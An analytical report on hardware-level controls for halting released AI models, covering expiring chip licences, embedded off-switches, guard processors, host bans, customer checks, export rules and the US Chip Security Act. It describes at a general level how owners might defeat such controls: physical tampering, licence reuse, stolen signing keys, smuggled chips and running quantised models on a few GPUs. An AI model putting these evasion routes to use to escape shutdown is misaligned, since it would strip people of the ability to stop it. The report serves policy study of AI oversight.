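An AI chip could stop a downloaded model without anyone changing the model's file. Under a scheme called offline licensing, the chip works fully only while it holds an unexpired licence, a small file that a regulator or another authority has signed. This licence is a permit for the hardware, separate from the copyright licences that come with open-weight models. To shut the chip down, the authority stops issuing new licences.

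The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed such licences in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), arguing that export controls on AI chips are not enough on their own. Knight reported in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (2024) that a government or international regulator could issue the licences and cut off access to AI training by refusing to renew them.

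As with encrypted weights, the scheme relies on expiry because the chip's owner could block an order to stop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls a time-limited licence the only reliable kind of remote off-switch.

### From licence to shutdown

The simplest detailed design comes from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. It works as follows:

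1. The authority writes a licence that names one chip, has its own number and states how much work the chip may do. It signs the licence with a secret key.
2. The owner loads the licence onto the chip. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the file can arrive by any route.
3. The chip checks that the signature is genuine, that the licence names this chip and that its number is higher than any the chip has already used.
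4. The chip records the number, so that the owner can't use the same licence twice, and adds the permitted work to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts until it receives another valid licence.

The meter could count calculations, data transfers or energy use, and O'Gara and colleagues note that modern GPUs already track many of these. Petrie chose clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's work, because their count closely tracks how long the chip is in use and every AI chip can count them.

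The example licence in Petrie's paper allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for an AI chip, this would last about a week. But owners would want a few spare licences to avoid interruptions. An owner with five unused licences could keep the chip running for

5 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 1.7 billion ≈ 2.9 million seconds, or 34 days

after the authority stopped issuing them. The owner could also save the spare licences for an emergency. Petrie suggests that the authority could demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

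A chip without a licence could also slow down instead of stopping. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a scheme from RAND in which an unlicensed GPU drops to 1% of its normal performance. This would make training a large model impractical, but someone could still run one. If speed fell in proportion, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take about 17 minutes. That would be too slow for a business serving customers, but someone who needed only a few answers about a weapon might accept the delay.

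Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggest another compromise, which is to let unlicensed chips always perform a basic set of safe actions, such as work on a small cluster. This would spare many harmless users from a shutdown. But a released model may need only a small cluster to run, so a fallback designed to prevent large training runs could leave it working normally.

### One switch for every model on the chip

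A chip licence works the same way regardless of which model the chip is running. Without a valid licence, the chip would stop running a stolen model or one whose refusals somebody had trained away, whatever the holder did to the weights. No control inside the weights can stop a model however the holder changes them.

Withholding the licence would also stop everything else on the chip. If a hospital used the same GPUs to run a dangerous released model and to analyse scans, the authority could stop both or neither. The authority would need to know which chips were running the model, unless it was prepared to stop a great many others too.

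Petrie (2025) suggests in a later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, that future licences could be more selective, permitting only particular model weights or approved workloads. A list of banned weights would probably miss fine-tuned versions. A list of approved weights would block those versions, but every business would then need approval for its own fine-tuned model.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues point out that even if a chip could identify the model, it couldn't detect whether someone searching for software flaws meant to fix or exploit them.

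### Three places to put the check

Petrie wrote or helped to write all three of the main designs. They differ in how deeply the check is built into the hardware.

| Design | Where the check happens | New hardware needed? | Weakness the authors acknowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing (2024) | The chip's existing control software | No | Physical attacks on the chip |
| Embedded off-switches (2025) | Thousands of small circuits across the chip | Yes, a redesigned chip | Years of work that needs the chip designers' help |
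| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (2025) | A separate processor in a protective enclosure | Yes, though possibly as an addition to existing chips | States can probably break the best current enclosures |

### Could existing chips do it with new firmware?

A manufacturer could add the licence check to chips already in use by updating their firmware, the low-level software that operates a chip. The chip would have to run only firmware signed by its manufacturer, reject older versions that lacked the check, and have some memory that the owner couldn't easily alter. Petrie infers from Nvidia's public documentation that the H100, a common data-centre GPU, has all these features.

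It is less clear whether the H100 has enough protected memory to record used licences. Petrie thinks it might have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence permanently used up one bit, a chip with 100 unused bits and a five-year life could accept one licence about every 18 days. Daily licences would need more than 1,800 bits. A chip with too little memory could instead request fresh approval each time it started, but this would make the system more complicated.

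Petrie acknowledges that firmware licensing is vulnerable to physical attack. An owner might also try to reuse licences, interfere with the meter or disable the part that halts the chip. There are known defences against reusing licences, but tampering with the meter is hard to prevent in general. Petrie expects physical attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

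The manufacturer can also weaken the system by mistake. If it signs firmware with a serious flaw, a chip that hasn't yet moved to a later version can keep using the flawed one indefinitely. Anyone who stole the manufacturer's signing key could write firmware without a licence check and make it look genuine.

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a basic proof of concept would take about three months, a sturdier version six months, and deployment as little as a year. Petrie was estimating the engineering work and didn't have access to the private details of any chip. Only the manufacturer can sign new firmware, so an outside team would need its help to deploy the system.

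### Ten thousand locks on one chip

Petrie's 2025 design spreads the licence check across the whole chip by adding thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls something simple but essential, such as addition or data routing, and stops its part of the chip when its own allowance reaches zero. Since an error in one part can spoil an entire calculation, an owner trying to bypass the check would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

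Each block starts with no allowance when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the authority. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so the owner cannot reuse an old one. The block checks the signature before increasing its allowance. The blocks in the main design hold no secrets, so the owner has no key to extract from the chip.

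The blocks would take up surprisingly little space. Checking a signature needs about 9,000 logic gates, or fewer than 40,000 transistors in total for each block. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the most this would add is

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.005, or 0.5%

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* questions the figure of 40,000 transistors per block. Experience with bank cards and payment terminals suggests that defences against physical attacks need considerably more circuitry. But even if each block were five times as large, 10,000 of them would add only 2.5% to the chip's transistor count, so the number of transistors is unlikely to be the deciding obstacle.

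The large number of blocks is meant to make physical attacks unreliable. Suppose someone has to alter 5,000 blocks and has a 99.9% chance of altering each one without ruining the chip. The chance of getting through all of them is

0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%

This calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. A flaw in the design might affect every block at once, in which case 10,000 blocks would be no better than one. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block, including some that don't rely on random numbers and some that don't use cryptography at all. But anyone who stole the authority's signing key could issue valid licences to every chip that accepts that key, however many blocks each chip had.

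Petrie also lists practical problems. The blocks could complicate the chip's layout, and a faulty block could stop a legitimate user from working. Each renewal would send about 10 kilobytes of random numbers out of the chip, which could worry operators of disconnected sites who don't want any data to leave. Outsiders would also need to inspect the design and manufacture before trusting the chip. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the available ways to protect chip production and found no single technique sufficient.

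The paper presents no working chip or test results. Its figures for size and security are calculated from other people's circuits, so an engineering team might find problems that the calculations don't show.

### A processor that guards the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would add a second, smaller processor to monitor the AI chip and enforce rules on it. These rules could require a licence that expires, limit how much computing goes into training a model, or require a safety test during training.

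The guard processor and the AI chip would sit together in an enclosure that detects tampering. If someone tried to open it, the system would erase its secret keys and could also disable the AI chip permanently. The tamper detector would be separate from the guard processor so nobody could set it off remotely.

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) distinguish an enclosure that disables the chip when someone tampers with it from a simpler one that only reveals tampering. Like the tamper seals proposed for servers, the simpler enclosure deters only owners who fear getting caught, so an off-switch for any other owner needs the enclosure that disables the chip.

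Some of the necessary technology already exists. Petrie and Aarne found four devices sold by IBM and Private Machines that held the highest rating under a US standard for protecting cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken these four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. But the devices protect small processors, while an AI chip may give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the enclosure without leaving an opening for attackers. Petrie and Aarne also concede that states can probably defeat today's best enclosures.

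The guard processor could also slow the AI chip down. One version would encrypt all data leaving the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the fast connections between H100s would take the equivalent of about 3% of the chips' computing power. They think AI companies might normally accept an extra cost of only 1% to 2%, or 5% if regulations required it.

Petrie and Aarne expect a working system to cost between $10 million and $100 million to develop. However, the plan prioritises an enclosure that reveals tampering, and leaves one that could resist a determined government as a possible separate project. An off-switch that works against an unwilling owner could therefore cost more and take longer to develop.

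### What has anyone built?

Intel On Demand, which sold customers licences to unlock extra features on their processors, worked somewhat like offline licensing. It shows that a chip can turn functions on after checking a licence. It is much weaker evidence that a chip could shut down completely against its owner's wishes, because customers who didn't buy the extra features could still use the rest of the processor.

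Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining is a closer precedent for a restriction that owners wanted to remove. In February 2021 Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 graphics card would mine the currency Ethereum at about half speed, hoping to keep more cards available for gamers. The next month, it accidentally released software that lifted the limit. Nvidia later put a limiter on other cards, but by May 2022 miners could use publicly available software to restore full speed on most of them.

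The limiter had to recognise mining and leave games alone, whereas a licence check can treat all work the same. Petrie therefore expects licensing to be simpler to build. But a mistake like the accidental release could undermine firmware licensing too. The miners also had a financial reason to keep trying to get around the limiter, and businesses that had spent millions of dollars on chips they could no longer use would have a similar reason.

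There is much less evidence that a complete off-switch can be built into an AI chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 kinds of hardware control on a four-step scale, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It places embedded off-switches, on-chip metering and hardware-enforced licences on the third step, "requires R&D", which covers ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

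This rating seems fair, but it comes from a review of published work up to April 2026, so it would miss any prototype a chip company had kept secret. It also gives little weight to existing parts. The H100 already has secure start-up and counters that track its work, and Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use. The counters would be the cheapest starting point, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist the chip's owner.

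Newer work is still some way from a licensed AI chip. *WADJET* (2026), published in November, is about authorising whole computing jobs on FPGAs, chips that users can reconfigure after manufacture. Petrie and Aarne suggest FPGAs as one option for the guard processor, because outsiders can audit their configuration. But leading AI models run on other kinds of chips, and designs can't simply be copied between the two.

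Some chip security proposals don't include a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund supports software that confirms a chip's approximate location, and says this software couldn't slow or disable the chip. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that a draft of the Chip Security Act, a US bill, avoided mandatory kill switches and postponed any decision on throttling until after a feasibility study.

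### Unlocking 13 chips instead of 10,000

The designs mainly aim to prevent unauthorised use of very large numbers of chips. Petrie's 2025 paper sets its threshold at 10,000 or more chips, and the main attacker it considers is a secret, non-state project with a budget of $1 billion. This focus makes sense for preventing the training of a leading model.

Someone who has downloaded a model needs far fewer chips. For a leading open model of about one terabyte, and H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, the number is

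1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5

Thirteen chips could therefore hold the weights, although running the model would take some extra memory. If unlocking a chip cost $20,000 (an invented figure), unlocking 10,000 would cost $200 million, but unlocking 13 would cost $260,000. A control that works very well against secret training could therefore still fail to stop a well-funded criminal group from running a released model.

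*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that imperfect hardware controls would be enough against companies and criminal groups if removing them cost more than complying. A free, automatically renewed licence would easily meet this standard for most businesses. A criminal group might have no legal way to get a licence, so even a very high removal cost might not meet the standard.

One clear advantage of chip locks over locks on weights is that nobody can copy an unlocked chip. The next person has to unlock their own chip or get access to one already unlocked. This advantage disappears if the lock can be broken through a software flaw or a stolen signing key, because the same method could then work on every similar chip.

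### Who would hold the signing key?

Whoever controls the signing key decides which chips may run. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes using chip licences to limit AI agents, treats this control as a central question of governance. A single holder could abuse the power or have the key stolen. If a disaster destroyed every copy of the key, all the chips that relied on it would eventually stop permanently.

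The designs therefore allow several authorities to share control. If a licence needs signatures from k of n authorities, a thief has to steal k keys to issue one. To stop the chips, the number of authorities that must refuse to sign is

n − k + 1

For example, with five authorities and three required signatures, any three could stop the chips by refusing to sign. If all five had to sign, a thief would need all five keys, but any one authority could shut down every chip, whether through a political dispute or a computer failure. If one signature were enough, a thief would need only one key, and the chips would stop only if all five authorities refused.

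Disagreement matters more for a licence than for most shared decisions, because if the authorities can't agree, the licences run out and the chips stop. Longer licences would give them more time to settle a dispute, but would also make a shutdown slower.

Chip companies would also need a reason to build the system. Both Petrie and CNAS (2024) suggest using export rules to give them one, by letting them sell chips with suitable safeguards to customers who would otherwise face restrictions. This might persuade manufacturers to add the safeguards to exported chips, but it gives less reason to add them to chips sold at home.

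### How long would it take?

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all leading AI chips would take one to four years. Older chips would remain useful for developing the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so the full transition would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the time a manufacturer started work. If one started at the end of 2026, the transition would be complete between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

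*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a similar estimate from the 2024 CNAS report: 18 months to four years for development and four more years for the chips to become widespread, or 5.5 to eight years in total. The two estimates aren't independent, because Onni Aarne worked on both. Petrie and Aarne also say that designers might be able to add the equipment to existing chips, and that deployment could then take only two to four years.

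FlexHEGs were originally meant to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for a wave of new data centres. That now looks very unlikely, because no complete prototype was publicly known by April 2026. Each year of delay adds more chips without a licence check to the world's supply.

These timelines also measure when older chips would stop being useful for developing the most advanced models. A chip too slow for that can still run a trained model, so a downloaded model could avoid the licence check for much longer than eight years.

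## Would control over chips and data centres reach the machines that run released models?

Governments can restrict computing even if chips have no built-in off-switch. Several already limit who may buy the most advanced AI chips, and since November 2026 the United States has also limited who may rent them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives three reasons computing is easier to control than data or algorithms. Large projects use enough power that outsiders can detect them, sellers can refuse to supply advanced chips, and the number of calculations roughly indicates how capable the resulting model will be. These reasons apply much better to training a model than to running one.

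### Thousands of chips to train, one to run

Suppose a developer trains a model with 120 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token, so the total is

6 × 120 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ calculations

An H100 that managed 400 trillion useful calculations a second would need about 570 years to do this. Ten thousand of them could finish in about three weeks, but they would have to work as a single machine. The chips must combine their results after each step before any can start the next, so developers usually put them close together and join them with very fast links.

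Running the finished model takes only about two calculations per weight for each token, and separate copies can run on unconnected machines. The same H100 could do the arithmetic for a 500-token answer in less than a second, but in practice the answer takes longer because the chip has to keep reading the weights from its memory.

The main requirement is therefore enough memory to hold the weights:

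memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

For 120 billion weights stored at 4 bits each, this gives

120 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 60 billion bytes, or 60 gigabytes

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each, but users can round them to 4 bits afterwards, usually with a small loss of quality. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with weights already at roughly 4 bits, so it can run on a single 80-gigabyte chip, leaving about 20 gigabytes for the conversation and other working data.

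| Number of weights | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | 80-gigabyte chips needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | 1 |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | 1 |
| 320 billion (the size of GLM-5.3) | 640 GB | 160 GB | 3 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | 7 |

A model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each takes up one terabyte and needs 13 such chips. Someone with fewer chips can keep part of the model in ordinary computer memory, but it will answer more slowly.

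Smaller models also keep improving, so the hardware needed for a given level of ability falls. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that a single top-end gaming card, costing less than $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warned that developers may tune small open models to do well on tests, so the lag in practical work could be longer. The lag may also have changed, since the estimate is more than a year old. If the estimate is roughly right, denying someone data-centre chips would delay their access to a given level of ability by perhaps a year or two.

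The difference in scale also affects detection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Inspectors might find such a site from its electricity supply or its heat. An H100 draws at most 0.7 kilowatts, less than an electric kettle.

### Could a ban on hosts be enough?

Most people who use an open-weight model depend on a company to do so. They download it from a site such as Hugging Face, rent a machine to run it on, or pay a provider that has already set it up. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, bases his case for enforcement on this dependence. He opposes a general ban on open models but wants the government to test them for danger, as it does with closed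 ones, and to ban those that fail.

MacCarthy argues that a US ban could reach Hugging Face and the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Copies would still circulate, but ordinary companies would find using one as unattractive as buying stolen card details. He compares the ban to laws against guns and copyright infringement, which governments enforce even though some people break them.

This argument is convincing as it applies to businesses. A bank is very unlikely to build its customer service on an illegal model, and a cloud company could withdraw a popular model from thousands of customers in a day. A ban would also make altered versions harder for casual users to find.

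MacCarthy overstates his case when he writes that bad actors "would have to" use such a platform or a cloud company. People got Meta's leaked LLaMA weights through BitTorrent, and Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models without safeguards were on at least one platform besides Hugging Face. MacCarthy also gives no figures for how many users depend on the companies he lists. The journalist Tony Peng, whom he quotes, expects that a US ban would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the weights.

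Cloud companies also differ in whether they can tell which models their machines are running. A company that sells answers from a particular model knows which model it is running and can remove it. A company that rents out bare machines may know only that a customer has loaded a large file. It could look for files identical to the banned one, but rounding or fine-tuning the weights produces a different file. If the customer uses the encrypted enclaves that cloud companies now sell, the company can't look inside them.

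A ban on hosts leaves at least four ways to keep a model running.

**Offshore providers.** MacCarthy considers companies and customers outside US jurisdiction the real enforcement problem. He proposes cooperating with China on a narrow set of shared dangers, and notes that the US and China already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centres. He also wants to require all developers to follow US safety rules before they can sell in the American market, which would give China a reason to negotiate. This requirement might persuade a developer that wants American customers, but it would put little pressure on a small hosting company that has none.

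One data-centre chip or gaming card is enough to run many models, so the easiest way for a careful criminal to avoid the ban is to buy one.

Export rules govern future sales, not chips already sold. *The Chip Security Act*, by the campaign group CAIS Action Fund, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. If each had 80 gigabytes of memory, together they could hold more than 10,000 copies of a one-terabyte model. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes a new US proposal that would stop Nvidia selling its Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. But the H200, one generation older, has 141 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold two copies of a model with 120 billion weights.

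**Chips made elsewhere.** Huawei and other Chinese companies make their own AI chips, which an American regulator can't license or switch off. A companion proposal would restrict sales of the Dutch and Japanese machines that chip factories need. This could slow Chinese production but wouldn't affect chips already made.

### Checking who rents the chips

Cloud companies could do more if they knew their customers better. Banks have to verify who owns an account, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a similar duty for companies that rent out large amounts of computing. These companies would check a customer's identity, who ultimately owns and runs the business, and what the customer wants the chips for. A 2023 US executive order called for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

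The same paper rates these checks as feasible in the near term, because they need engineering and coordination but no new science. Their main weakness is that a customer can split a large job among several companies or countries. One proposed remedy is for each company to count the chip-hours a customer uses and raise a warning as the total approaches a legal limit. The company wouldn't need to look at the customer's data or code.

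Both the weakness and the remedy concern large jobs. Someone running a released model on one rented chip doesn't need to split the job, and their chip-hours would look like those of any small business. Software that classifies work from its power use and network traffic wouldn't help much either. In one set of experiments it recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but identifying a particular trained model is a different task. Nobody has systematically tested how well such software performs when customers disguise their work.

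Identity checks are more useful after something has gone wrong. If investigators traced an attack to a rented machine, the cloud company could tell them who had rented it, close the account and warn other companies. The risk of being identified would also deter some people from misusing rented machines. But the checks burden honest customers, who have to hand over personal details, and people in countries that companies decline to serve because the checks aren't worth the trouble.

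The newest American rule shows how far the current approach is from controlling individual models. On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a rule on remote access to AI chips, which it says is meant to stop companies avoiding export restrictions by renting computing in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies that are based, or whose parent company is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

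"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a score that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Thirteen H100s, enough for a one-terabyte model, come to 1.7% of that threshold. The rule adds together data centres that work as one, so a customer can't avoid it by spreading a large job over linked sites. But a Chinese company that only wanted to run a released model could rent many times what it needed without reaching the threshold. The threshold is sensible for a rule meant to slow the training of rival models.

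### A licence from a worldwide authority

If national rules leave gaps, an international authority might close them. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button" that could halt dangerous training anywhere in the world. It combines three kinds of control:

- hardware limits, such as chip licences that expire and caps on the number of calculations
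- tracing, including a worldwide register of chips and identity checks on buyers
- legal limits on who may make, sell and export chips

The team borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, and argues that the system would collapse if any of its three parts were missing. The team doesn't assume that governments are willing to build the system, and accepts that some of the hardware isn't ready. Other researchers have proposed an International AI Agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that all these plans rely on technical tools that don't yet exist in a form governments could trust.

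They also aim at training. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ calculations as a possible starting limit, above which a project would face closer scrutiny. Someone running a model with 120 billion weights would take a very long time to reach it, even if the model used all its weights for every token:

10²⁵ ÷ (2 × 120 billion) ≈ 42 trillion tokens

At 1,000 tokens a second, this would take about 1,300 years. To reach people who run released models, the authority would have to require licences for even small numbers of chips, and eventually for good gaming cards. It would then supervise millions of owners instead of a few hundred large data centres, and intrude far more on ordinary computing.

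A much less ambitious worldwide licensing system has already failed. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers and required licences for advanced chips around the world. Industry and several allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including a category for controlling exports of some model weights, according to Morrison Foerster. That category had never applied to published weights. The Diffusion Rule came from a single country that designs most of the world's AI chips. An authority that needed the agreement of China, the United States and everyone else would be harder to set up.

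### What would the Chip Security Act require?

The main American bill on controls attached to chips is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to combat smuggling. In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, proposed adding a version of it to the annual defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip.

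Exporters could meet this requirement in several ways. Inspectors could visit the site and count the chips, or an American company that controls the chips could certify that none is missing. Each chip could also exchange signals with a trusted server at a known location. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be.

The signals give only a rough position. CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a figure of about 20 miles at best from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Either would usually be enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

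Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, so owners might move chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but nuclear inspectors do use short-notice visits to guard against the same problem.

Industry has given mixed signals about whether location checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who supports the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment.

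Nvidia's actions since then support Foster's account. On 30 November it announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes this as part of a wider effort on export compliance. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date.

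None of this would stop a model. The location checks show the authorities roughly where a chip is, but not what it is running. The June text also excludes chips inside the United States and chips, such as gaming cards, that nobody designed or marketed for AI data centres, so it would not cover people who run released models on either. At most, inspectors could use a register of exported chips to decide where to look if governments later agreed to shut something down.

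### Does it order a study of kill switches?

Accounts of the bill differ on this, mainly because its wording has changed. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* says the bill would require a study of mechanisms that check a chip's work or change how it functions, by slowing it down or through a kill switch. A marked-up draft from July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), fits this description, as it includes methods for verifying workloads and for modifying the functionality of illegally acquired chips.

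The June 2026 text still requires a study of stronger mechanisms, but neither of those items is on its list. The department would examine ways to prevent tampering and "any other method" it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. For each method, it would have to estimate the cost, the risk of introducing new weaknesses, and how much someone would have to spend to defeat it on a large scale. Those estimates would be useful for any future off-switch, because nobody has yet published a reliable figure for what removing one would cost.

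The first study would be due within two years. The department could then take up to two more years to require any improvements it chose, so a law passed in December 2026 might not lead to stronger mechanisms until late 2030. Rehman notes that an earlier version allowed one year for the study and required the department to act on the result, whereas the newer wording only permits it to.

Under another clause, nothing in the bill may be read as directing the department to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The law therefore wouldn't oblige the department to require a kill switch, but the clause doesn't plainly prevent the department from choosing to do so after its study. CAIS Action Fund overstates the clause when it says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Still, a court might well read the clause as a sign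 that Congress didn't want them, and a manufacturer would certainly argue so.

The bill now has a good chance of becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to the think tank American Compass. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item republished by Senator Jim Banks's office, reported that by mid-July senior senators planned to include it in a package of changes to their own defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

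Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and that leaders in both chambers had already agreed to include them. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. It had not released the final text as of 4 December, so the kill-switch clause and the study could still change.

### Who would buy a chip that someone else can stop?

The suggestion of such a switch has caused trouble for Nvidia. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and that American experts had said Nvidia already had the technology to locate its chips and shut them down remotely. It asked for documents about possible "backdoors", hidden ways into the hardware,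 but published no evidence that the H20 contained one.

Nvidia replied publicly within a week in a post by its chief security officer, David Reber, titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." Reber wrote that Nvidia's chips have no kill switches and shouldn't have any, because a built-in switch would be a permanent flaw outside the owner's control and would help hackers. He distinguished this from optional software that helps owners monitor their own machines. Fleet Intelligence began as that kind of software, but a neocloud that must install it to do business with Nvidia now has little choice about using it.

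Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position, since customers are less likely to buy a chip that a foreign government can disable, but the objection could still be right. A state that controlled the licences for another country's chips could threaten to disable those used by that country's hospitals, banks and armed forces during a trade dispute or a war. The threat might work even if the state never carried it out, and the other country would have a strong reason to buy or build chips without a switch. By August 2025, Chinese authorities were already urging local companies to avoid the H20, according to Bloomberg.

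The switch would also attract attackers. If all the chips in a country relied on licences from one office, someone who wanted to disrupt its economy could attack that office instead of thousands of data centres. They could do this without stealing a key, by keeping the office offline until the licences expired.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy fears that even the bill's location checks could create new weaknesses. Critics have compared the checks to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government encryption device with a built-in way for officials to read messages. The government abandoned it after a public outcry. CAIS Action Fund replies that location software would use secure channels already in Nvidia's chips and would run separately from the customer's work. This is a good defence of location checks, but not of an off-switch, which must be able to stop that work.

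Supporters of an off-switch can answer that several states could share the signing authority, as the designs for chip licences allow. If seven states each held a key and a licence needed four signatures, no state could cut off another's chips by itself, and an attack on one office wouldn't stop licences from being issued.

Sharing control reduces the danger of blackmail, but it also weakens the switch. With three reliable allies, a state could always collect the four signatures it needed to keep its own chips running. This would protect it from its rivals, but it would also prevent the other three states from stopping a dangerous model on its chips. Requiring all seven signatures would let any one state stop such a model, but would bring back the danger of blackmail.

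The United States would also have to give up an advantage to share a switch with China. Most leading AI chips are American designs, so it could in principle build a switch that only it controlled, and it would gain less from a shared one. China would have to trust hardware designed by its main rival, or persuade the rest of the world to trust its own. If either country refused, its companies could keep making chips without a switch, and running a released model would take only a few of them.
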